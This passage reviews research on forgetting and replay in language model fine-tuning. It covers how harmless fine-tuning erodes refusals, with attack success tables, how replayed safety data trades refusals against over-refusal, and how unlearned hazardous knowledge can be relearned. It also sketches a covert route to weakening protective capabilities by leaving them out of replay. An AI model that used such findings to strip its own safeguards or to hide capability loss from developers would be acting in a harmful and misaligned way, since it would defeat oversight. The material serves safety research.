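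Jain and colleagues made this comparison with language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had seen no twists in pretraining. In one version of the experiment, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories:

| Retraining steps | Had learned twists, then learned to omit them | Had never learned twists |
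|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model's early lead suggests that it had kept much of what it needed to write twists. The control had caught up after 3,000 steps, so a single late measurement would have missed the difference. This experiment is the closest to a case of withholding, because the training specifically taught the model to leave twists out. But faster relearning can't show whether the model was withholding twists or the ability was merely hard to reach.

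Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on single invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version of the model learned the statement. A control trained on the name and the answer equally often but never together, and a third version learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on the same stream of other facts, without replay, until the first version had lost most of its advantage.

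When Zhou taught the correct fact again, the version that had once known it learned faster than the control. The version with the wrong answer did not, so practice at answering the question didn't explain the gain. Earlier knowledge gave a modest saving of about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four updates needed to learn a completely new fact. This saving stayed nearly constant while the model's remaining advantage on the fact fell and partly recovered, so current accuracy was a poor guide to how much earlier learning would speed up relearning.

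Faster relearning doesn't mean that a whole skill survived. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% the decoder reached with scrambled audio. Yet when models returned to their first language, they learned it 14% faster than models without early exposure to it.

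The surviving traces were mostly in the lowest four of 12 layers, which process sound before the model distinguishes speech sounds such as vowels and consonants. The higher layers kept almost nothing. Replacing the lowest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language removed much of the advantage. The models seem to have kept some of the early sound processing useful for the language but lost most of the skill built on it.

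### Spurious forgetting

Retraining a model on a fact teaches it the fact again, so it is hard to tell whether the fact had been erased or was only hard to reach. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by retraining the model on some old facts and testing it on others.

In one study, researchers pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as when and where each was born. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

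To find out what had survived, the team took versions of the model from throughout this training, retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts about those people, this retraining could not have supplied them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and reached 96% for the version at the end of training.

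Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on both underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task, and that early training on the new people disrupted only the alignment. Replaying a fifth of the old data during training also restored performance. Without replay, freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

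### Forgetting that reverses itself

Forgotten facts sometimes come back without any retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented people, each with its own list of hometowns and employers. They then taught it about new people whose hometowns and employers all came from the second list. Recall of facts with answers from the first list collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined.

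Questions about hometowns have similar wording, so they produce similar internal activity. Each update for a new person therefore also moves the activity for every old person. To a first approximation, the internal state *h* for an old fact changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = −*α* *δ̄*

where *α* measures how much the questions have in common and *δ̄* is the average error signal from the new facts. If all the new answers come from one list, their errors push in the same direction and add up. If they come from both lists, the errors largely cancel.

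Suppose the model is asked about a person it learned about earlier, and it gives the correct city a score of 5, the next-best city on the same list 4, and the best city on the other list 3. A shared shift that adds 3 to every city on the other list raises its best city to 6, so the model now answers with that city. The old fact seems lost, but the correct city still outscores every other city on its own list, and removing the shift would restore the right answer.

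Training alone can remove the shift. A normalisation layer limits the size of the internal signal, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has begun to learn the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them too, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, which causes the slow decline at the end.

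Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. When it learned random facts about invented people, its recall of real facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as in the smaller model. Its recall of the old facts never recovered when it learned the manufacturers of real products instead. A product's type partly predicts its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful for the new facts and training never reversed it.

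Most of that steady decline came from old facts becoming hard to reach rather than being erased. When the team removed the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also weakened recall of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones.

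### Solutions that reasoning models lose

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion weights on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They saved eight versions during training and counted the questions that at least one saved version answered correctly but the final version got wrong.

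These made up 15% to 19% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and 6% to 30% of MATH-500, another mathematics test. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the figure was 39% to 56%. (The abstract calls these shares of the final errors, but the tables give shares of all questions.)

The GPQA figure probably greatly overstates forgetting, because the test is multiple-choice. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of eight checkpoints would answer 90% of questions correctly at least once, but only 25% correctly at the last checkpoint. It would score 65% on this measure without learning or forgetting anything. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the mathematics tests.

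Li and colleagues recovered many of the lost solutions by spreading their attempts across saved versions of the model. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised the share of 2024 AIME mathematics competition problems solved by more than 19 percentage points. But the method relied on the old weights, so the result doesn't show that the final model still had those solutions.

Sampling the final model many times is a better test than checking a single answer, because a solution that the model produces on 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, a Qwen model was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Cryptarithm puzzles, in which letters stand for digits. It solved 31.8% of the test puzzles with one attempt and the same percentage with 64. Once the model had stopped producing correct answers to a training puzzle,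 there was nothing to reward, so it couldn't relearn the solution through further reinforcement learning.

Replaying the model's own past successes raised the share of problems solved to 58.6% with one attempt and 59.4% with 64. The replay rule favoured problems the model had recently solved least often. For a larger Qwen model trained on mathematics, replay raised the share solved within 64 attempts from 68.8% to 75.5%. The experiments did not test whether a model relearns lost solutions faster than a model that never found them learns them, so the lost solutions may have been overwritten or may only have become very improbable.

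### When hidden knowledge disappears

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked knowledge as it was first suppressed and then lost. They used an artificial language in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. A model pretrained on all six was then trained on text that used only three. It soon stopped producing the other three, but it could still interpret them correctly in its input for orders of magnitude longer before that ability also declined.

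The suppression of the behaviour and the later loss of the underlying knowledge depended differently on the learning rate, *η*. Suppression occurred because the new data consistently pushed the model away from the missing expansions, so its weights moved a distance proportional to *ηt* after *t* steps. The later loss came from random variation between batches of training text. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows as *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed to reach a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for suppression and 1/*η*² for the later loss. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behaviour last three times as many steps and the knowledge nine times as many.

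A model trained on English and French text showed a similar sequence when training continued on English alone. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French, but until about that step it recovered its French immediately when French text returned. After that, its ability to relearn French dropped significantly. Results with English and Turkish were similar, but in two Qwen programming models with up to 1.5 billion weights, this delay between losing a skill and losing the ability to relearn it appeared only in some cases.

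These runs did not use replay. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the later loss and could prevent it, but did not stop the initial suppression. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, could make the knowledge disappear sooner.

Lack of capacity can also force a model to actually overwrite old knowledge, as in the nearly full model described earlier. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, more than three times as many as that model saw. Such models may have little room for new knowledge, but the studies that found hidden knowledge did not measure how full their models were.

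### What this means for replay and testing

A skill that seems lost can return after harmless training. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on later ones. Palit and colleagues cite older experiments in which networks recovered forgotten associations by learning unrelated ones. So a developer who tests a model once and finds a skill missing can't assume it will stay missing after a customer fine-tunes the model.

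If the knowledge has been overwritten, no prompt can recover it from the weights. The user has to supply the missing information in the prompt, or the developer has to train the model on it again.

The two kinds of loss also require different replay data. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, training on questions about some people restored access to facts about others, so a small sample of the right kind of task could protect many facts it didn't contain. Slow erosion affects facts individually, so replay protects few facts outside the sample. The choice of examples should therefore matter more in long training runs and in models near capacity than in a short fine-tune of a model with spare capacity.

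## Does replay decide whether safe behaviour survives later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data often makes it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Replaying a few hundred safety examples can prevent most of this loss of safety, and in several experiments it left models safer than they were before fine-tuning. The usual side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. The outcome depends on which examples are replayed and on whether training teaches new refusals or only preserves the model's existing behaviour. How the examples are chosen matters most when there are few of them or when the dataset they come from is poor.

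### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Two other harmless datasets had similar effects.

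The damage was uneven, with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the most affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some subjects better than others, though the pretraining text could also be the cause.

A model can lose its refusals without learning anything harmful, because refusing is only a default. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why this default is fragile. Alignment may mostly change the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Pretraining, which involves far more data, may also pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. If the first explanation is right, a small shift in how answers begin could turn many refusals into full answers, because each token depends on the ones before it.

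A customer who chose the learning rate by task accuracy alone would tend to pick one that does more damage to refusals. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. Raising the learning rate tenfold usually improved performance on the new task, but weakened refusals considerably more than the lower rate did.

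### Early attempts to mix in refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Most of these examples paired a harmful request with a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the models much less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests. But with 2,000, the main model treated more than half of 50 harmless test questions as dangerous. These questions only sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds.

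The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests written as instructions. However, Bianchi and colleagues started from models with no safety training, so their experiment shows how to add refusals but doesn't test how to keep existing ones.

Qi and colleagues tried the same safety examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already aligned. Mixing 250, 500 or 1,000 of them into the Alpaca data reduced the share of answers rated most harmful from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. All three are far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and the largest set did no better than the smallest. Public safety examples were evidently a poor replacement for whatever OpenAI had used to align the model.

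### Three tasks in six orders

Customers may fine-tune a model several times, and each round can weaken its refusals further. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders.

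The safety measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model complied with, as judged by another language model. The table gives this rate at the end of each sequence, without replay.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
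| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Average of the six orders | 68.7% | 33.5% |

Every sequence made both models less safe, and the worst results came when science questions were last. The science data was not especially harmful by itself. Llama's attack success rate rose only to 10.4% when it trained on science first, but averaged 47.7% when science came last. The damage from a dataset therefore depends on what the model learned before it, so a customer who tests each dataset separately could underestimate the risk.

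Safety did not decline at every step. In one sequence, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the final round, which used code. But training only on code, in three successive batches, still made both models less safe, raising the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### Teaching refusals or copying the old model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built one replay buffer of 500 examples and used it throughout. It held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The harmless requests resembled harmful ones, so they could teach the model where to stop refusing.

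A developer can use the same buffer for ordinary next-token training on the supplied answers. The developer can also use it for logit distillation, as in Dark Experience Replay, which trains the model to match the original model's outputs on those answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each method alone, both together, and neither.

The next table shows averages over three of the six task orders, so its figures without replay differ slightly from those above. The last two columns show how often the models refused harmless requests on two tests, XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

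| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
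| Llama, supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, output matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance in both models. It also made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, five times as many as before. Output matching prevented the decline in safety and changed little else. Combining the two methods reduced over-refusal compared with training on the supplied answers alone, but Mistral lost some of the safety gain.

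In Mistral, the two methods together lowered attack success by less than the sum of their separate effects. Supplied answers lowered it by 68.6 points when used alone, but by only 39.6 points when output matching was already in place. Matching keeps the model close to its original behaviour, while supplied answers move it away.

The contrast does not seem to be an artifact of the training procedure. The replay runs involved slightly more weight updates than the runs without replay, so the team also ran a version without replay losses that matched the replay runs' number of updates. Its attack success rates were within about three points of those in the table. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

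A check on Gemma 2 9B, also with one task order, gave results in the same direction. Supplied answers lowered attack success from 2.1% to 1.2% and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6%, while output matching left attack success at 2.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that they did not test larger models, reasoning models, or attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

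### Why output matching keeps old faults

Like the KL penalty described earlier, output matching preserves the old model's mistakes. The original Mistral complied with about half the HarmBench requests, and after output matching it still complied with nearly half. The original Llama refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Fine-tuning without replay happened to remove most of this over-refusal, and output matching brought it back.

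Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so bad examples in the buffer did not cause these faults. The faults appeared on requests outside the buffer.

Suppose the original model refuses one harmful request in the replay buffer 70% of the time and a related request outside it 40% of the time. Harmless fine-tuning lowers these rates to 50% and 20%. Output matching moves the refusal rate for the buffered request back towards 70%. If both requests depend on similar weights, the rate for the related request moves back towards 40%, but output matching doesn't push it higher. Training on a supplied refusal keeps pushing the rate for the buffered request towards 100%, which can raise the rate for the related request well above 40%. It can also cause over-refusal by making the model refuse harmless requests that look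 similar.

Training on supplied refusals is therefore closer to new safety training than to strict replay. Training on 350 refusals made Mistral, which was weakly aligned, much safer than it had originally been, so the result can't show that Mistral retained its original alignment.

### Harmless requests in the buffer

With the buffer still at 500 examples, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared the original 70:30 split between harmful and harmless requests with an even split. They used Mistral, two task orders and both replay methods together.

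| Measure | First order, 70:30 | First order, 50:50 | Second order, 70:30 | Second order, 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 8.3% | 13.8% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 17.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | 58.8% | 48.0% | 64.6% | 50.0% |

Replacing 100 refusals with 100 helpful answers lowered over-refusal on the harder test by 11 to 15 points and raised attack success by 1 to 6. This is direct evidence that changing a buffer's contents without changing its size can change a model's behaviour, but two runs on one model are too few to establish the best ratio of refusals to helpful answers.

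*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a larger effect when it added one harmless request for every harmful one. The harmless requests imitated the elaborate framing that people use to trick models. In a model with 8 billion weights, the refusal rate for harmless requests like these fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when training used the hardest harmful requests available, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when it used a random selection. Adding the harmless requests also doubled the size of the training set, so both the amount of training and its content changed.

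Even when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer was split equally between harmful and harmless requests, Mistral refused about half of OR-Bench-Hard. One possible reason is that the harmful requests were plainly worded, while the harmless ones were elaborately framed, like attempts to trick the model. A model could partly fit this buffer by refusing plain requests on sensitive subjects and answering elaborate ones. Adding plainly worded harmless requests to the buffer would test this explanation.

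### What task scores and internal measurements miss

These changes barely showed in scores on the new tasks. Mistral's final score for code, which measures similarity to the correct text, was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, up from 9.8 before fine-tuning. Replaying safety examples didn't hurt performance on the earlier tasks either. The average drop on those tasks was at most 1.2 points with replay, compared with up to 2.3 without it. Testing only the new task would have made the models look nearly identical, even though one complied with 70% of harmful requests and another refused 66% of difficult harmless ones.

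Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked for a warning sign inside the network. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls much of its refusal behaviour. To find this direction, they averaged the activity on 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average on 112 harmless ones. They then compared the direction before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change.

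In Mistral, the similarity was 0.976 after output matching, 0.718 after training on supplied answers and 0.737 without replay. The direction had therefore turned about as far in the safest version, which complied with 1.0% of harmful requests, as in the least safe one, which complied with 69.6%. The direction tended to be preserved when the original behaviour was, whether that behaviour was good or bad, so its similarity did not indicate how safe the model was.

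Next, the team removed each model's own refusal direction while it responded to 60 other harmful prompts. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after training on supplied answers. The model trained on supplied answers seemed to have another way to refuse. Its refusals may depend on several directions, or on a single one that the team missed by measuring only one layer.

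When Llama was fine-tuned without replay, the direction changed little (0.891), and removing it still eliminated 65% of the remaining refusals. Much of the old mechanism had evidently survived, even though the model complied with harmful requests several times as often. This resembles the hidden skills described earlier.

### Replay against other ways of preserving safety

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared six continual-learning methods in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first aligned Llama 2 7B themselves on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, so the replay buffer could draw on the model's real alignment data. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. The methods with a buffer used safety examples equal in number to 5% of the task data.

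| Method | What it does | Attack success, mathematics | Attack success, sentiment | Attack success, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Trains on the task alone | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark Experience Replay | Matches old outputs on safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a small unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
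| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Matches old internal activity on the new data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both stages after training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

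The three methods that used stored safety examples did best. Of these, Refresh Learning lowered sentiment accuracy from 95.4% to 87.3%, while Dark Experience Replay and A-GEM stayed within three points of ordinary fine-tuning on every task.

Learning without Forgetting came close without replaying any data. It trains the new model to process the customer's data much as the old one did, which kept most refusals in place. Replay is therefore an effective way to preserve safety after harmless fine-tuning, but not the only one.

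Output matching looks far better here than in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, where Mistral still complied with 30.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after output matching, close to its original 35.8%. A more likely explanation than the choice of tests is that Alssum and colleagues' model had just been trained on thousands of safety examples, so matching its outputs preserved good behaviour. The tests can't fully explain the gap because both studies used AdvBench.

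When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced attack success rates of 77% to 87%. Dark Experience Replay kept them below 6%, and reducing its buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised the rate on the mathematics task only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Learning without Forgetting also kept attack success low with this proportion of harmful data, but its rate rose to 55.6% when the proportion was a fifth.

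Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in this harmful-data setting. On average across three tests, the model refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests after Dark Experience Replay, 1% to 3% after Learning without Forgetting, and about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replaying safety examples seems to cause more over-refusal than preserving internal activity on ordinary data.

Methods without replay can have a similar trade-off. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried SafeLoRA, which restricts weight changes using the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned predecessor. In Llama, it reduced attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, it didn't make Mistral any safer.

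### Choosing which safety examples to add

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tests the choice of replayed data most directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset, which contains four kinds of example: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, unnecessary refusals of safe requests, and ordinary answers to safe requests. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

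One of their selection rules therefore used only such refusals and drew evenly from different categories of harm. The table compares these "diverse refusals" with a random sample of the same size. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and attack success is measured on a separate set of requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. With no safety data, the harm score was 2.37 and attack success was about 58%.

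| Examples added | Harm, random | Harm, diverse refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, diverse refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, random choice lowered the harm score by 0.89 and better selection lowered it by another 0.29. By 1,000 examples the advantage had shrunk to 0.04, which is within the range of uncertainty. A larger random set could also make up the difference. On a straight line between the results for 150 and 250 examples, about 205 random ones would have matched 150 diverse refusals. (The abstract describes the added data as 0.05% of the training set, but 150 examples out of 20,000 is 0.75%.)

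Extra safety examples take little compute to train on, but Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added more of them. A small, well-chosen set might achieve the same safety with fewer needless refusals.

Covering the categories evenly and using refusals both seemed to help. With 150 examples, drawing evenly from the categories without requiring refusals gave a harm score of 1.32, between the scores for random choice and diverse refusals. But another selection method did worse at that size when restricted to refusals (1.44 instead of 1.29), and it was run only once at each size, so it is uncertain how much coverage and refusals each contributed.

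Pham and colleagues describe their subject as forgetting, but name their main model only as Llama 2 7B, not as the aligned chat version. If it was the base model, the main experiment measured how efficiently examples add safety. Selection also made a modest difference in two other models they tested, which were certainly instruction-tuned. With 100 examples, choosing refusals for diversity rather than at random lowered the harm score from 0.83 to 0.70 in Llama 3 Instruct and from 1.09 to 0.97 in Qwen2.5 Instruct.

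### When safety data makes a model less safe

Pham and colleagues drew from one fairly clean dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared selection rules on two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, and found that the choice of dataset could matter more than the choice of rule. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The figures below are average attack success rates.

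| Safety examples | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Diverse refusals | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' selection | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails almost tripled the attack success rate. Even diverse refusals from that dataset left the model less safe than no safety data. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples. Pham and colleagues note that the BeaverTails answers marked as safe include ordinary helpful answers as well as refusals, and training on the helpful answers could encourage a model to comply.

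Selecting examples helped much less with Aegis, and random examples from Aegis did better than the best selection from BeaverTails. A developer would gain more by checking where the examples come from than by refining the selection rule.

Zhang and colleagues' own rule selects the harmful requests that the target model is furthest from refusing. For each request, it compares the model's own answer with the refusal in the dataset. It scores each answer by how closely the internal activity it produces resembles that of known refusals, then picks the requests with the largest gap between the two scores.

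A simpler experiment supports this idea. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests it had answered unsafely led to lower attack success in all three models.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did the opposite, excluding from their buffer every harmful request the original model failed to refuse. That makes sense for preserving old behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' choice makes sense for repairing it, but a developer whose model is already safe has less to gain from looking for failures.

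### Letting the model supply its own safety data

A customer who lacks the original alignment data can use the model to generate a substitute. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model write harmful requests and answer them. They mixed these pairs into the fine-tuning data at a rate of 10% and tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five tasks. The table shows the average share of harmful answers for two of the models.

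| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | Not available |
| Self-generated, unfiltered | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Self-generated, unsafe answers removed | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Self-generated, unsafe answers corrected | 0.50% | 0.58% |

For OLMo 2, the only one of the four models with public alignment data, self-generated text worked as well as the original data. This is encouraging, but the model was so safe to begin with that there was little room for one method to do better than another.

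For Llama 3, plain self-generated replay barely helped. The model had complied with some of the harmful requests it generated, so replay trained it on those mistakes as well as its refusals, much as output matching preserved Mistral's faults. Removing the unsafe answers helped only a little. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing them with refusals and representing these difficult cases well in the training data. A separate safety classifier identified the unsafe answers, so the most effective method relied on information from outside the model.

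A larger share of safety data was not always better. When Fang and colleagues raised it from 10% to 30% while training Llama 3 on mathematics, harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that so much extra text adds noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries, but they did not test this.

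## Can replay choices change safety-relevant capabilities unnoticed?

Replay choices can probably change safety-relevant capabilities unnoticed, but the replay experiments described so far have shown this only for refusal. The closest evidence for other capabilities comes from machine unlearning, in which developers train some knowledge out of a model while rehearsing the knowledge they want to keep. The choice of rehearsed text affects what else the model loses, and average scores can hide these losses. Further training on harmless text can also restore the removed knowledge.

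### Protective capabilities lost by accident

A protective capability is one that lowers risk, such as recognising harmful requests or being well calibrated. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A choice of replay data could damage calibration unnoticed only if the new training disturbs calibration, the replayed examples don't cover it, rehearsing other skills doesn't protect it indirectly, and nobody tests it afterwards.

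The last condition is easy to meet. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, gets 20 wrong, and warns that it is unsure about 15 of those 20. After further training, it still gets 80 right but warns about only 3 of its wrong answers. An accuracy test would not detect the drop in warnings.

None of the studies described so far varied the content of replay while holding its amount fixed and then measured calibration or honest reporting of uncertainty. Thede and colleagues came closest, since they tested truthfulness and hedging, but they either compared general data with none or replaced the whole training mixture. A KL penalty should preserve calibration on the replayed text because it holds the model's probabilities steady there, but it may not preserve calibration on other questions.

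### Hazardous capabilities kept by accident

Replay could also preserve dangerous knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. Replay makes a difference only if the new training would otherwise weaken that knowledge. Much knowledge survives a short fine-tune without replay, so replay should matter mainly in long training runs, or after a developer has tried to remove the knowledge.

In one measured case, output matching preserved a harmful behaviour, Mistral's readiness to comply with harmful requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with knowledge, which arose while the researchers were developing a way to remove hazardous information from models. They collected harmless biology and computer-security text for the model to replay, hoping to protect its ordinary knowledge of those subjects. But removal worked better when the replayed text was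 quite different from the hazardous material, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. They attributed the difference to the model relearning the removed material from related text.

Self-generated replay could cause the same problem. If a developer samples text from a model before removing hazardous knowledge from it, some of those samples might restore that knowledge when replayed. Sampling after the removal would reduce this risk.

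### Removing knowledge on purpose

In machine unlearning, a developer supplies a forget set representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. Training changes the model's responses on the forget set and holds them steady on the retain set, so the retain set is a replay buffer.

Li and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, and experts removed anything too sensitive to publish.

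Their removal method works on *h*, the network's internal activity at one layer. If *h*₀ is the activity in a frozen copy of the original model, the two parts of the loss are

*L*_forget = ‖*h*(*x*_f) − [*h*₀(*x*_f) + *c**v*]‖²

*L*_retain = ‖*h*(*x*_r) − *h*₀(*x*_r)‖²

and training minimises *L*_forget + *α* *L*_retain. On forget text *x*_f, the first part pushes the activity a distance set by *c* in a direction *v*. On retain text *x*_r, the second part keeps the activity where it was. In the first version, called CUT, the direction came from comparing the model's activity when told it was a novice in a subject with its activity when told it was an expert. The better-known version, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), uses a random direction.

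CUT lowered the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but within MMLU, scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those on college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues note that with Wikipedia text as the retain set, the method can't be used to select exactly which knowledge to keep.

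Unlearning trains directly against its target, so it allows more deliberate control than leaving a skill out of a replay set, which weakens the skill only if the new training damages it. Someone trying to weaken a protective capability covertly by omitting it from replay would need control of the data and some idea of which skills depend on rehearsal. None of the studies described so far tested such an attempt.

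### How the retain set shapes the damage

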